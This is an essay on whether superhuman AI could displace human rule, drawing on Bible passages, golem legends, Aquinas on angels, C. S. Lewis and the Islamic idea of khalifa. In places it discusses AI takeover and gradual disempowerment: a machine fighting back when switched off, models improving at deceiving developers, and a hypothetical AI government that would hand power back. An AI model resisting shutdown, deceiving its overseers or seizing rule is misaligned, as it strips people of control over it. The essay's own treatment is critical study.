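AI might matter most because it replaces people who can refuse orders. In 1 Samuel 22, King Saul orders his guards to kill the priests of Nob for helping David, but they refuse. Doeg the Edomite then kills eighty-five priests at Saul's command. An AI that carried out every order would give any ruler a servant as willing as Doeg, which is alarming whether or not one believes in demons. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about obedience in automated security forces.

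Stringfellow gives the point a theological basis in his view, quoted by Loftin, that freedom exists only among people in conflict with the established order, such as "prisoners, resisters, fugitives, and victims". Loftin doesn't discuss AI, but if whatever freedom remains inside an institution belongs to clerks and guards who might disobey, replacing them with AI removes it. Such freedom may achieve little, however. The guards at Nob refused Saul's order, but he needed only one willing man, Doeg. AI systems could also refuse orders, because developers already train them to refuse some requests. But the developers then decide which orders an institution's workforce will refuse, and they can change their minds.

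### Whether Paul meant spirits

Clinton Arnold, a New Testament scholar, argued in *Ephesians: Power and Magic* (1989) that the powers in Ephesians are personal spirits. Ephesus was famous for magic, and in Acts 19 converts there burn magic books worth fifty thousand silver coins. Ancient spells call on spirits by titles similar to those in Ephesians. People who had worn charms against spirits would hardly have taken "the world rulers of this present darkness" to mean human government. A reader commenting on *Stringfellow on American leaders* also objects that Ephesians contrasts the powers with flesh and blood, while governments consist of people.

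Those who see the powers in institutions can point to Luke 12:11, where Jesus uses the same pair of Greek words for officials who will interrogate his followers. They can also say that a company isn't flesh and blood, since it survives the death of everyone who works for it. That is true, but a first-century Ephesian is unlikely to have had it in mind, and Arnold is probably right about what the letter meant to its first readers.

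Stringfellow could still be right about institutions, since Arnold himself allows that spirits can influence them. But if the powers in Colossians 2:15 are spirits, then God has disarmed spirits, and Stringfellow can't cite the verse as a promise that God has already defeated institutions such as the housing agency.

### Blame and evidence

Talk of the powers can also sound like an excuse for human wrongdoing. *Unmasking the Powers by Walter Wink* objects that Wink turns angels into psychological archetypes and so does away with "personal agency and moral culpability". It proposes literal fallen spirits instead, but blaming a spirit would seem to give a director an even better excuse. Blaze Media's *The real AI danger is not godless machines but godless men* avoids the problem by calling AI a mere object and placing responsibility on its makers, many of whom it considers godless.

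Stringfellow wouldn't think it enough to convert the makers. He criticised American churches of both left and right for assuming that society changes when enough individuals do. The missionary theologian Lesslie Newbigin rejected the same assumption (Pappalardo 2015). Even if a saint ran the housing agency, the government would still be threatening to close it. But the director chose the rule, and though pressure explains her choice, she is still to blame for it. Loftin also reads Stringfellow this way, and says of the powers that "Their guilt is our guilt." Guilt shared that widely covers the director and the claimant's landlord alike, so anyone assigning blame also has to ask who could have refused and what would have happened to them if they had. Stringfellow's insistence that leaders are prisoners makes this harder to ask about the people who had the most power.

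Ted Lewis, in the Ellul Forum, also asks why anyone should speak of a spiritual dimension if social analysis can explain what institutions do. Part of Stringfellow's account can be tested. If survival is every institution's ruling principle, institutions should outlast their purposes. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, and after a vaccine arrived in 1955 it took up birth defects instead of closing. But the Rosenwald Fund, which built schools for Black children in the American South, spent its money and shut in 1948, as its founder had wished. Survival is therefore a strong tendency but not a universal rule. Researchers could also compare agencies that replaced their staff with AI and agencies that kept their staff, to see which were slower to drop a harmful rule.

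A comparison of that kind would not detect a spirit behind either agency. Dawn believed in such a spirit but didn't present that belief as a forecast. She asked how churches should resist, and her answer included holding goods in common and welcoming strangers. These practices would at least give shelter to families whose claims the agency refused.

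## Golem legends and servants that escape their makers

Jewish storytellers described a trap like that of the housing agency's director, who could not drop a harmful rule without losing the agency. Their trap involves one maker and one servant, a golem, which is a human figure that a sage forms out of earth and brings to life with Hebrew letters or a name of God. In the best-known version, the golem grows dangerous and its maker struggles to stop it. Most of this plot is less than four hundred years old, though writers on AI often treat it as an ancient warning, and the older texts focus on a different concern.

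### Rava's silent man

The word *golem* appears once in the Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where it refers to the psalmist's body before God had finished shaping it. The rabbis used it for Adam before he had a soul. Sefaria's *What is a Golem?*, a collection of texts in translation, includes a midrash in which God leaves Adam in that state until the rest of creation is complete, so that nobody can say Adam helped create the world.

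The founding golem story is in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), though it doesn't use the word "golem." Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, says that righteous people could create a world if they wished, since only sins separate them from God. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. "You were created by one of our colleagues," Rabbi Zeira tells him, as translated in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). "Return to your dust!" The passage also describes two other rabbis who study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and produce a calf, which they eat.

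Nobody explains why Rava made the man or why Rabbi Zeira got rid of him, and nobody criticises either of them. Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, reads the calf as a joke about humans who imagine themselves omnipotent, because the two rabbis tried to make a person and managed only a calf. But the passage doesn't say they were trying to make a person, and making a calf every week doesn't sound much like failure.

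### Ben Sira's golem and the architect

The Jewish pietists of the twelfth- and thirteenth-century Rhineland turned golem-making into a ritual. Eleazar of Worms told his readers to knead fresh mountain soil in running water, shape it into a figure, and circle it while rapidly reciting pairs of letters. Reciting them in reverse returned the figure to the earth. In the encyclopaedia entry reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, finds no early source that mentions any practical use for such a golem. Moshe Idel later surveyed dozens of these texts in *Golem* (1990). According to The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, his survey shows that trouble controlling a golem appears only from the early modern period, and very rarely even then. The thirteenth-century mystic Abraham Abulafia did warn of physical danger, but from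 mispronouncing a letter, which could move one of the speaker's own limbs out of place.

In one medieval text, from about 1170–1250, a golem gives a warning. The prophet Jeremiah and his son Sira study the Book of Creation for three years and make a man with the words "The LORD God is truth" on his forehead. The man uses a knife to scrape the first letter off *emet* ("truth"), leaving *met* ("dead"), so the words now read "The LORD God is dead." Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks the man why he did it.

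The man answers with a parable about an architect whose work nobody could copy. Two men pressed him to teach them his craft. Once they had learned it, they quarrelled with him, set up on their own at lower prices, and took his customers. The man says that now that Jeremiah and Sira have made a man, people will think there is no God except these two. On his advice, they write the alphabets backwards, and he turns to dust. Jeremiah concludes that people should study such things to learn the Creator's power, but not practise them.

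The fear in this story is that humans will displace God, at least in public opinion. Nobody is afraid of the golem, which arranges its own destruction. To find a warning about AI here, a reader has to put humans in God's place as the architect and AI systems in humans' place as the pupils, who learned from human work and now sell the same services for less. That reading is closer to gradual disempowerment than any of the later legends, because the pupils never attack the architect but take his customers. However, the parable is about honour and trade, and the pupils don't govern the cities they build.

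Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic* quotes another version, from the end of the thirteenth century, in which Adam too had *emet* on his forehead and God could kill him by erasing a letter. Humans therefore also have a stopping device, which God can always reach.

### The boots in Chelm

Idel quotes a Polish kabbalist who wrote about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, some fifty to seventy years after Elijah's death in 1583. In that account, Elijah's golem does hard work for a long time with *emet* hanging from its neck, until Elijah removes the word for an unstated reason. The golem neither grows nor threatens anyone.

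In a letter by the German poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674 and summarised in On the Main Line's *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011), Elijah makes a golem for housework and it keeps growing. Erasing the first letter of *emet* from its forehead would stop it, but he can no longer reach. He orders it to bend down and take off his boots. When it bends, he erases the letter, and the clay falls on him and crushes him. Jakob Grimm published much the same story in 1808 without naming Elijah, and blamed the golem's height on its maker's carelessness.

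Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi descended from Elijah, learned a milder version from his father. Leiman (2007) translates it in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* Elijah sees the golem growing and fears that it will destroy the universe. The golem scars his face as he takes the holy name out of its forehead, and then it crumbles.

Emden's golem may have been fighting back, as Russell expects a machine to do if it foresees being switched off. Arnold's golem obeys its last order, and Elijah removes the letter as planned, but the golem collapses on him and kills him.

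A country in the handover case could suffer the same fate even with a perfectly obedient AI. Suppose the government orders it to shut down at noon, and it does. By the end of the week, the shutdown has left pensions unpaid and hospital shifts unscheduled, because nobody remembers how to do the work.

The trick with the boots, however, depends on the golem being stupid. A superhuman AI would presumably wonder why its maker was suddenly making such an unusual request.

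According to Gelbin's *The Golem*, the template for today's story first appears in Arnold's letter. She reports that, earlier in the century, a Jewish convert to Christianity had apparently called golem-making Jewish sorcery. The earliest record of the runaway golem is therefore a Christian's account of what Polish Jews said, written when such tales could serve as accusations. This is a reason to be cautious about calling the story Jewish wisdom about technology. Emden's family tradition suggests that Arnold didn't invent the golem's growth, but Emden wrote decades after Arnold's letter was printed.

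### Prague and the sorcerer's broom

Judah Loew ben Bezalel, the Prague rabbi known as the Maharal, died in 1609, and no source from his lifetime connects him with a golem. Scholem thought storytellers transferred the legend to him from Elijah, probably in the later eighteenth century. Edan Dekel and David Gantt Gurley date the Prague version to the first half of the nineteenth century, according to a summary of their research in Penn Press' *Paul's Pick*.

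In the version that Leopold Weisel published in 1847, Loew's golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets, and it doesn't grow. Loew keeps it alive with a holy name in its mouth, which he takes out before every Sabbath so that the golem can rest. One week he forgets, and the golem tears down houses and uproots trees. By now it is the Sabbath, when nobody may create or destroy anything. But the city's oldest synagogue has not yet begun its service, so Loew decides there is still time. He takes out the name and never makes another golem. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath to save a life, so he could have taken it out in any case.

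Rabbi Loew's weekly deactivation of the golem is more instructive than its rampage. Chopping wood is forbidden on the Sabbath, so his household didn't practise the golem's job, but it learned every week that it could live without the golem for a day. A finance ministry would need a stricter rule, such as writing every seventh budget without AI, to learn whether it could still do the work. Officials would complain about the wasted effort, and competition might well end the practice.

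Literal obedience entered the legend later still, with a book about Loew's golem that Rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909 and falsely claimed to have taken from an old manuscript. In the book, the golem protects the Jews of Prague against accusations of ritual murder, and The New Atlantis describes it as reasonable "in a literal-minded way". In one chapter the rabbi's wife tells it to fetch water for Passover, and it keeps fetching water until the house floods.

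Schäfer calls Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", about a broom that won't stop carrying water, a direct descendant of this sort of misuse, but the dates suggest the reverse. Goethe wrote the poem in 1797 and took the plot from the satirist Lucian. Weisel was already comparing Loew's golem to Goethe's broom in 1847.

The modern story, in which a servant obeys too literally, outgrows its maker's reach and hurts him when he stops it, combines several legends. The golem that grows and crushes its maker comes from the Chelm legend, and the maker who forgets to shut it down comes from Weisel. The literal obedience comes from Rosenberg, who probably owed it to Goethe and Lucian.

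According to the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, Dekel and Gurley read the Prague legend as a story about the limits of authority and the danger of one person having too much power. On that reading, the rabbi is the person to worry about, just as the owners of superhuman AI are the most likely usurpers.

### Wiener's game and Scholem's computer

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) barely mentions golems after the title. It relies more on tales like "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener argues that magic gives people what they asked for instead of what they meant, and that a machine with a goal may do the same. Russell's argument about badly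 written objectives derives from this one.

Wiener also asks whether a creator can play a genuine game against his own creature. God contends with the devil in the book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, but if God is all-powerful, the contest looks like a sham. Wiener thought computers made the question more immediate, because Arthur Samuel had written a draughts program that learned from experience and came to beat him. He suggests that God might lose his game too, if we set aside dogmas about omnipotence. Most Jews and Christians would not go that far, but their view leaves a gap in the dominion order, because humans lack the omnipotence that secures God's rule and could lose to what they make.

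Scholem took the golem comparison further than Wiener, mostly for fun. When the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot finished a new computer, he suggested calling it Golem Aleph. Chaim Pekeris, who had led the work on its predecessor, agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* describes the dedication on 17 June 1965, where Scholem said that the old golem had needed twenty-two letters and the new one needed only 0 and 1. He also predicted that computers would shrink, whereas the old golem had grown. He doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, and congratulated the modern kabbalists because theirs could, in some ways, learn. Then he told the golem and its maker to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

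Scholem was right that computers would shrink, although the ones that train leading AI models now fill buildings much larger than the hall that held Israel's first computer. His remark about learning is more serious. Unlike Elijah, who could see his golem getting taller, developers can't see a model getting better at deceiving them unless they think to test for it.

### Genesis for robots

Karel Čapek, who published *R.U.R.* in 1920, described the robot as "the Golem made flesh by mass production" in a 1935 interview that Sefaria quotes. His robots are living workers made in a factory whose director, Domin, hopes to free people from toil. In the text that Blackbird (2022) reproduces, Domin's colleague Alquist tells him that the shareholders dream of dividends. Domin replies that he never worked for those: "I wanted man to become the master."

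In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, people stop creating things and eventually stop having children once robots do the work, as Paulus recounts. Governments also use robots as soldiers. According to the introduction to the play's English edition, the robots win easily when they revolt because they outnumber humans and already do the fighting. The play thus shows a handover followed by a seizure of power, which is quick because humans have already handed over so much.

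The robots kill everyone but Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They don't know how to make more robots, and he can't rediscover the formula. Then he threatens to dissect one of a pair of robots, Primus and Helena, and each offers to die in the other's place. SuperSummary's *Act III Summary* describes how he sends them out as a new Adam and Eve and reads aloud from Genesis. In Čapek's Czech text the reading includes the command to fill the earth, subdue it and rule the animals. (American audiences at first saw a translation that considerably toned down the ending, according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*.)

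Alquist grants the robots dominion because they love each other, not because they won the war. Dorobantu also finds likeness to God in love and vulnerability, so he might recognise the image of God in Primus and Helena. But Alquist is a builder and has no authority to confer dominion by reading from the Bible, whereas Samuel had instructions from God before he anointed Saul. Čapek also makes the transfer easier to accept by leaving only one elderly man alive. In the handover case, billions of people still have a claim to rule.

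### What survives of the comparison

Rabbi Zeira recognised that a man made by Rava was artificial because the man did not reply to him. The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that the man was silent because Rava had not embedded a large language model such as ChatGPT. A prayer-book commentary of 1560 by Naftali Herz says that humans can make a creature but only God can give it speech. A believer could still hold this view by saying that a chatbot merely arranges words, but then Rabbi Zeira's test would no longer work, because something without real speech could still reply.

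Emden and his father, Zevi Hirsch Ashkenazi, discussed whether a golem could count toward the ten men required for public prayer, and decided that it couldn't. It is hard to see how a golem excluded from that role could be king. Ashkenazi gave a reason that doesn't depend on speech. He read the ban on murder in Genesis 9:6 as protecting only a human formed inside another human, so it didn't protect the man Rava made. That rule would exclude AI however intelligent it became. It would also permit people to destroy an AI that could think and suffer, which some readers will find harder to accept.

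The Atlanta Jewish Times article *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, written about sixty years after Scholem's speech, treats a golem without common sense as an example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue what people intend. It asks whether people could turn AI off for safety, as Loew did with his golem. That is the right question, but Loew's success is poor evidence that they could, because a golem that can't reason wouldn't think to resist being turned off.

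The golems in these legends can wreck a street or crush their makers, but they never rule or give orders, so the legends bear little on displacement as such. Rabbi Byron Sherwin makes them more relevant in *Golems Among Us* (2004), reviewed in The New Atlantis. He counts corporations as golems because people create them with words, in the form of laws, and can undo them the same way. He also defends technology by calling humans God's partners in creation, a phrase the review traces to a Talmudic passage (Shabbat 10a) about a judge who gives a completely true judgment, even for a single hour. If people become God's partners by judging truly, then courts that leave their verdicts to AI give up that partnership.

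Sherwin says it is time to stop creating when "the creatures we invent to serve us end up as our masters". His reviewer drily suggests stopping somewhat earlier. Elijah could have erased the letter while the golem was still shorter than he was, losing only a servant, but at that point the golem was doing the housework and hadn't hurt anyone.

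## Angels as a precedent for superhuman created minds

Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally believed that God made angels, as he made humans, and that angels know far more than humans do. In these traditions God still gave the earth to humans, though in the Qur'an the angels object. If humans have held this office all this time with cleverer minds above them, then the existence of a cleverer mind isn't enough to displace them. The golem legends don't cover this case, because a golem is stronger than its maker but much stupider.

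The precedent of angels counts against the competence argument, which Dorobantu raises and which would give dominion over the earth to whoever ruled best. By that standard, angels should have ruled the earth from the start. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology describes angels as "not central to the Christian gospel", and many people don't believe in them. But anyone who believes in angels and doesn't think they have displaced humans needs a further reason to think that superhuman AI would end human dominion.

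### Heirs and servants

Psalm 8:5 places humans just below *elohim*, which the ancient Greek translators took to mean angels. The psalmist sees no conflict between this lower rank and human rule over the earth.

Hebrews builds on the Greek version of Psalm 8. It calls angels "ministering spirits" whom God sends to serve the people who will inherit salvation (1:14). It then quotes the psalm to support the claim that God did not subject the world to come to angels (2:5-8). Its main purpose here is to show that Jesus ranks above the angels, not to defend human dominion in general. The passage is also about the world to come, so it leaves open who rules the present one.

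In 1 Corinthians 6:3, Paul, annoyed with Christians who sue one another in pagan courts, reminds them that they will judge angels and so can surely settle their own disputes. He may mean only fallen angels, and he doesn't explain how a lesser mind could judge a greater one. The idea isn't absurd, since a jury can convict an accountant of fraud without being able to do his job, as long as someone honest explains the books.

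The rabbis came closest to saying why God would prefer the less able creature. In the Talmud (Shabbat 88b-89a), the angels protest when Moses goes up to receive the Torah, quoting Psalm 8 to ask why God should be mindful of human beings. God tells Moses to answer. Moses asks the angels whether they were slaves in Egypt, whether they do any work they need to rest from, and whether they have parents to honour. The angels give in. The commandments suit creatures who get tired and jealous, and an angel's superior mind does not qualify it to keep them.

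### Angels who govern

Other biblical writers do put angels in charge of nations. In the standard Hebrew text of Deuteronomy 32:8, God divides the nations by the number of "the sons of Israel", but a copy among the Dead Sea Scrolls has "the sons of God", which most scholars consider the older wording. On this reading, every nation has a heavenly ruler except Israel, which God keeps for himself.

In Daniel 10, a heavenly messenger explains that he is three weeks late because the "prince of the kingdom of Persia" held him up until Michael, another prince, came to help. Readers usually take these princes to be angels. Persia also had a human king, Cyrus, who presumably didn't know about the conflict. If the angelic prince only watched over Persia, Cyrus still ruled it, but if the prince steered everything Cyrus did, Cyrus was like a minister who signs whatever an AI prepares.

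At most, humans have ruled the earth under angels who did not simply stay in heaven. Whether that counts as ruling depends on how much the angels leave for humans to decide.

### How Aquinas's angels know

Aquinas gave the most detailed answer. In *Of the Knowledge of the Angels*, he says that angels have no bodies of their own and therefore no senses, only intellect and will. A child learns what a horse is by looking at horses, but an angel can't, so Aquinas concludes in *Of the Medium of the Angelic Knowledge* that God must supply its ideas of things along with its nature. Higher angels need fewer ideas, he says, because each idea covers more, just as some people can grasp a great deal from a few hints while others need every detail spelled out.

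Humans have to reason from one known thing to the next. Aquinas, in *Of the Mode of Angelic Knowledge*, attributes this to "the feebleness of their intellectual light". An angel who knew the axioms of geometry would see the theorems in them at once, without a proof.

In *Of the Angel's Knowledge of Material Things*, Aquinas limits what angels can know. An angel knows the future only through its causes, as a doctor knows how an illness will progress, and it cannot foresee chance events. It also cannot read minds, though it can guess at thoughts from outward signs, much better than a doctor who detects some passions from the pulse. Only God sees what a person wills, because "the rational creature is subject to God only".

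Aquinas argues in question 93, available as New Advent's *The end or term of the production of man*, that angels are more in God's image than humans are, because the image lies chiefly in the intellect and angels have better intellects. Humans resemble God more in a few lesser ways, for instance because humans come from humans, as the Son comes from the Father. But those likenesses count only in a creature that has an intellect, since otherwise animals would be in God's image too.

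Aquinas holds that angels have more of God's image than humans do, yet humans still rule the animals. A theologian who followed him could accept that a rational AI had more of the image than any human without concluding that it should govern anyone. The AI would have to be capable of understanding, because Aquinas denies the image to anything without intellect.

### What the angels control

In Question 110, which is online as New Advent's *How angels act on bodies*, Aquinas writes that angels govern every physical thing, as a king's power governs a bailiff's. He quotes the third-century theologian Origen, who says that angels preside over beasts, trees and plants. God puts those same beasts under humans in Genesis 1, so in Aquinas's account human dominion has always been subordinate to that of angels.

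He also explains why one angel looks after animals and another looks after plants. God's wisdom "places different rulers over different things", even though the least angel could do either job. So appointment matters more than ability among the angels too, at least in deciding who gets which post.

Angels have limited power over their charges. They can move things around, but they can't turn one substance into another just by willing it. They have to use something like fire, as a cook does. They are even more restricted with humans. *The action of the angels on man* (Question 111, on New Advent) says that angels can strengthen a person's understanding, often without the person noticing, affect the imagination and the senses, and stir up anger or desire. Only God can change the will from within, so an angel has to persuade, and the person stays free to refuse.

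Aquinas argues in *Question 108* that angels and humans belong to different hierarchies because they receive God's light differently. He compares them to cities under one king that have their own laws and administrators.

In this attractive model, a superior mind could live alongside human rule by keeping to its own city, giving advice and leaving the decision to the person advised. But freedom of the will does little to protect human rule, because persuasion can be enough, as it was for the serpent in Eden. An angel who could make a whole electorate angry without anyone noticing could decide an election without overriding any voter's will. In the handover case, too, the ministers agree with the AI's drafts, and no AI overrides anybody's will. Aquinas's limit on angelic power would allow humans to lose all effective rule, so if angels haven't taken it from them, the reason must be that the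 good ones don't want it and God restrains the others.

### Lewis's Mars

C. S. Lewis imagined a planet ruled by an angel in his novel *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938). Ransom, a philologist who is kidnapped and taken to Mars, finds three intelligent species there. One is good at poetry, one at scholarship and one at making things, and none rules the others. They all obey the Oyarsa, an angelic being who obeys God. When Ransom describes the wars and slavery on earth, an old Martian scholar blames them on the lack of an Oyarsa. "How can creatures rule themselves?" he asks. He thinks rational creatures need angels to rule them, just as beasts need rational creatures.

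Augustine thought rational creatures were not meant to rule one another, so he would have approved of how the three species in C. S. Lewis's *Out of the Silent Planet* live together, with none ruling the others. He might have had doubts about the Oyarsa, the angelic being who rules all three.

Lewis gives the competence argument to a villain, the kidnapper Weston, who tells the Oyarsa that humans may take Mars by "the right of the higher over the lower". The Oyarsa is as far above Weston as Weston thinks he is above the Martians, and could have taken the earth on the same principle. But the Oyarsa's authority comes from God and covers only Mars.

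The Oyarsa rules Mars gently, but he is willing to use force. Long ago, when Mars began to die, some of its people might have built ships and invaded other worlds. The Oyarsa killed some of them to prevent this. Lewis expects readers to accept the killings because the Oyarsa is good and understands the situation better than his subjects do. As a novelist, Lewis can stipulate that a ruler is good, but if an AI killed people for planning to build rockets and gave the same explanation, hardly anyone would be satisfied.

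### Computers and angels

Writers have compared computers with angels for some time. *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology* (Kainz, 2011) matches the parts of a computer to Aquinas's account of angelic knowledge. Kainz compares a processor, which works quickly and without moving parts, to an angel's knowledge of itself, and an operating system to the ideas that God gives angels at their creation. Some of the pairings are weak. For example, he matches RAM with an angel's unchanging knowledge, although RAM loses its contents when the power is cut.

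*Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology: A Rejoinder* argues that nothing can bridge the gap between computers and angels, because angels know by intuition and computers don't. It recommends the gifts of the Holy Spirit, not computers, to people who want to know more as angels do. This reading of Aquinas seems right. Today's AI models learn from what people have written and often work through hard problems in steps, so by his standards they are more like very fast humans than like angels.

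The difference between angels and AI matters less for ruling than for metaphysics. If an AI finishes a budget before the finance minister has started, it is little help to him that the AI reasoned its way there. The difference, if anything, strengthens the human claim to rule. If humans kept their office beneath angels, whose minds are of another kind altogether, they can keep it beneath AIs that reason as humans do, only faster.

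In Public Discourse (2024), the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan describes having his undergraduates read Aquinas's treatise on the angels before classic AI papers from the 1980s and 1990s. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, also uses Aquinas as his example and compares humans with animals, angels and AI, their neighbours on an extended chain of being. He suggests that being the smartest species may not mean very much, and that the comparison could make people value what they share with other organisms. Moses gave the angels a similar answer when he asked about their parents.

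*Artificial Intelligence and Human Self-Understanding*, in the same journal, takes the harsher view that language models "understand nothing", less even than parrots, which at least know what hunger feels like. If so, AI falls far short of the angels. It might still displace people without understanding them, as a cuckoo takes over a nest without understanding it.

### Why angels are easier to live under

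Humans can live well alongside angels mostly for reasons unrelated to the angels' intelligence. One reason is that God gave angels their roles, whereas an AI would get its role from a company or a government ministry.

The good angels are also reliable. In CCEL's *Whether a beatified angel can sin?*, Aquinas says that angels who see God cannot sin, because they see goodness itself and can't want anything apart from it. He thinks this makes them freer than humans, since they can still choose among good things but can't go wrong. Their inability to sin comes from seeing God rather than from their intelligence, and he says any created nature can fail when left to itself. Developers can train a model to behave well and test whether it does, but they can't give it anything that would make failure impossible.

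Unlike an angel, which can preside over a valley without using any of its land, even a benevolent AI would need buildings, electricity and water. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for these resources.

Some angels fell. The Catholic Treasury Network, summarising Aquinas, says that the leader of the rebels was probably the highest angel, which would mean that the greatest created mind still chose to rebel. It adds that more angels stayed faithful than fell, because sin goes against nature and what goes against nature is rarer. This is less reassuring for AI, because each angel made its own choice, whereas a thousand copies of one model would share the same flaw. Aquinas also quotes John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian, who says that the devil had been one of the angels in charge of the earth. Lewis uses the same idea, and earth is the "silent planet"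 of his title because its Oyarsa turned evil.

Believers in angels already have an example of a superhuman governor, the devil, who went bad in the post most relevant to human rule. They think humans survived because God restrains him. The precedent shows that humans keep their right to rule when something cleverer comes along, but they can be sure of still ruling in practice only if it is good or God restrains it.

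### Guardians until the heir grows up

In Galatians 4:1-3, Paul describes an heir who has the right to rule but cannot yet exercise it. While the heir is a child, he is no better off than a slave, although he owns the whole estate. He lives under guardians and managers until the date his father has set. Paul says that "we" were children in the same way, enslaved to the *stoicheia* of the world, a term some translators render as "elemental spirits" and others as "basic principles". He is thinking mainly of the law of Moses, which he says in the previous chapter came through angels.

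One could defend a temporary AI government if, say, humans were likely to kill one another with engineered viruses within fifty years. The AI would take charge of the laboratories and the weapons, keep everyone alive, and give back control when the danger had passed. Humans would own the estate throughout. This would be neither a usurpation nor quite an abdication, just as parents who name a guardian for their children haven't abandoned them.

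A Christian might object that, for Paul, the heirs' childhood ended when God sent his Son, and that he asks the Galatians how they can want to go back (4:9). But Paul was writing about their standing before God. They still lived under a Roman emperor, and Paul didn't tell them that coming of age meant they should depose him.

The guardian analogy has a worse problem, because a child becomes more capable every year, partly through the education his guardian arranges, while people who hand government over to an AI become less capable as they stop practising. If the AI rules because humans can't, and humans can't because the AI rules, there will never be a good time for it to stop. A real guardian would have to teach people to govern. It might return one area of government at a time, letting them make mistakes in managing fisheries before it gave them back control of the army.

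Somebody also has to set the date when humans are ready to govern. In Paul's example, the father sets the date in advance, and neither the guardian nor the child has a say. Likewise, in Jeremiah God gives Babylon seventy years. No prophecy gives a date for AI. If the AI judged when humans were ready, it could honestly keep finding them unready, since they would always be worse at governing than it was. If its owners judged, they would have a strong incentive to delay. If voters fixed a date in advance, they would need a way to enforce it. The Romans limited a dictator to six months, and the rule held for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit at the head of an army nobody could resist.

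Lewis shows a guardianship that ends properly. In *Perelandra* (1943), the sequel set on Venus, the angel who rules the planet hands it over to the first man and woman after they pass the kind of test that Adam and Eve failed. The angel is delighted to give up its rule, but the couple couldn't have forced it to, so the handover depends heavily on the angel's goodness.

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, argues that people have a moral duty to make sure that AI never becomes humanity's master. That would rule out fifty years of AI rule as well as permanent rule, even if humanity really were about to destroy itself. But the heir in Galatians 4 has a father who can dismiss his guardians, while people under an AI would have to dismiss it themselves, unless God did it for them.

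## Islamic vicegerency and the possibility of being replaced

In the Qur'an, the angels object to humans before any exist, whereas in the Talmud they object when Moses comes to collect the Torah. God tells them he is putting a *khalifa* on the earth (2:30), and they ask why he would put someone there who will cause corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him. God says he knows things they don't. He teaches Adam all the names, then asks the angels to name what he shows them. They can't, because they know only what he has taught them, but Adam can. God then orders the angels to bow to Adam. They all do, but Iblis, the devil of the Qur'an, refuses.

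In Qur'an 7:12, Iblis explains his refusal to bow to Adam by saying that he is better, because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. God expels him for arrogance and doesn't discuss whether fire is better than clay.

Still, God seems to answer the angels by pointing to something Adam does better than they do, which gives the competence argument some support. That support is weakened because God announces the appointment before he teaches Adam anything, and Adam knows the names only because God taught them to him and not to the angels. In two other versions of the story (15:28-29 and 38:71-72) there are no names, and God tells the angels to bow once he has breathed his spirit into Adam. Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* says this breath gave life to Adam's body. An AI could learn every name and still lack that breath, though nobody can observe it in another person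 either.

### Deputy, steward or successor

The Arabic root of *khalifa* means to come after. Hedges (2015) writes in *When is a Caliph not a Caliph?* that a caliph is literally someone who replaces a person who is dead or gone. Some Muslims, including the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Taymiyya, have objected to the phrase "khalifa of God" because God is neither dead nor absent. According to a well-known report, Abu Bakr, the first caliph, refused the title and said he was only the successor of God's messenger.

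Ja'far Sheikh Idris (1931–2025), a Sudanese philosopher who taught in Riyadh and later in Virginia, rejected "vicegerent of God" as a title for humanity. According to Islam.wiki's introduction to his work *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, he argued that *khalifa* in the Qur'an often just means that one people follows another, and that the Qur'an reserves sovereignty for God and calls humans his servants. He was arguing against Abul A'la Maududi and Sayyid Qutb, whose political theology made humans God's deputies with authority to govern and reshape society. Idris preferred to call humans trustees, who manage what they don't own on terms they can't change. Rabbani, a scholar answering a reader's question, also denies that humans succeed God, and quotes the medieval commentator Ibn Kathir, who took the word to mean that human generations succeed one another.

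*Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture* (Lazhar, 2023) defends the view that humans are God's deputies. Some scholars call this idea an innovation that began with the Egyptian reformers Muhammad Abduh and Rashid Rida around 1900. According to Mehdi Berriah's review of the book, Lazhar answers them with sayings attributed to Muhammad, his companions and the next generation. He also argues that God's announcement to the angels is unlikely to have meant that humans would have successive generations, since every species has them.

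That is a good reply to Rabbani, but it works less well if humans succeeded a different kind of creature, because God would then have been telling the angels something new. Al-Tabari, whose commentary dates from around 900, records a tradition that the jinn, spirits made of fire, lived on the earth first. They killed one another until God sent an army of angels to drive them out. This would explain how the angels guessed that Adam's descendants would shed blood. Al-Tabari also records the view that a khalifa judges between creatures on God's behalf. Both readings are more than a thousand years old, so neither side can dismiss the other's as modern.

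Lazhar thinks the deputy's job is to preserve the balance God established in the soul, in society and in nature, and to restore it where it fails. He calls this humanity's particular form of worship. He rejects the most popular modern account, that the job is to populate the earth and use its resources. God doesn't mine copper, for example, so nobody can mine it on his behalf.

If Idris is right, humans took over the earth from earlier occupants, and the word *khalifa* does not imply that they will be the last. On Lazhar's account, humans could lose something under AI rule even if the AI managed rivers and fisheries so well that nature had never been in better balance. A Muslim can't have someone else say his daily prayers for him, and if keeping the balance is also worship, people who leave it to a machine have stopped worshipping in that way.

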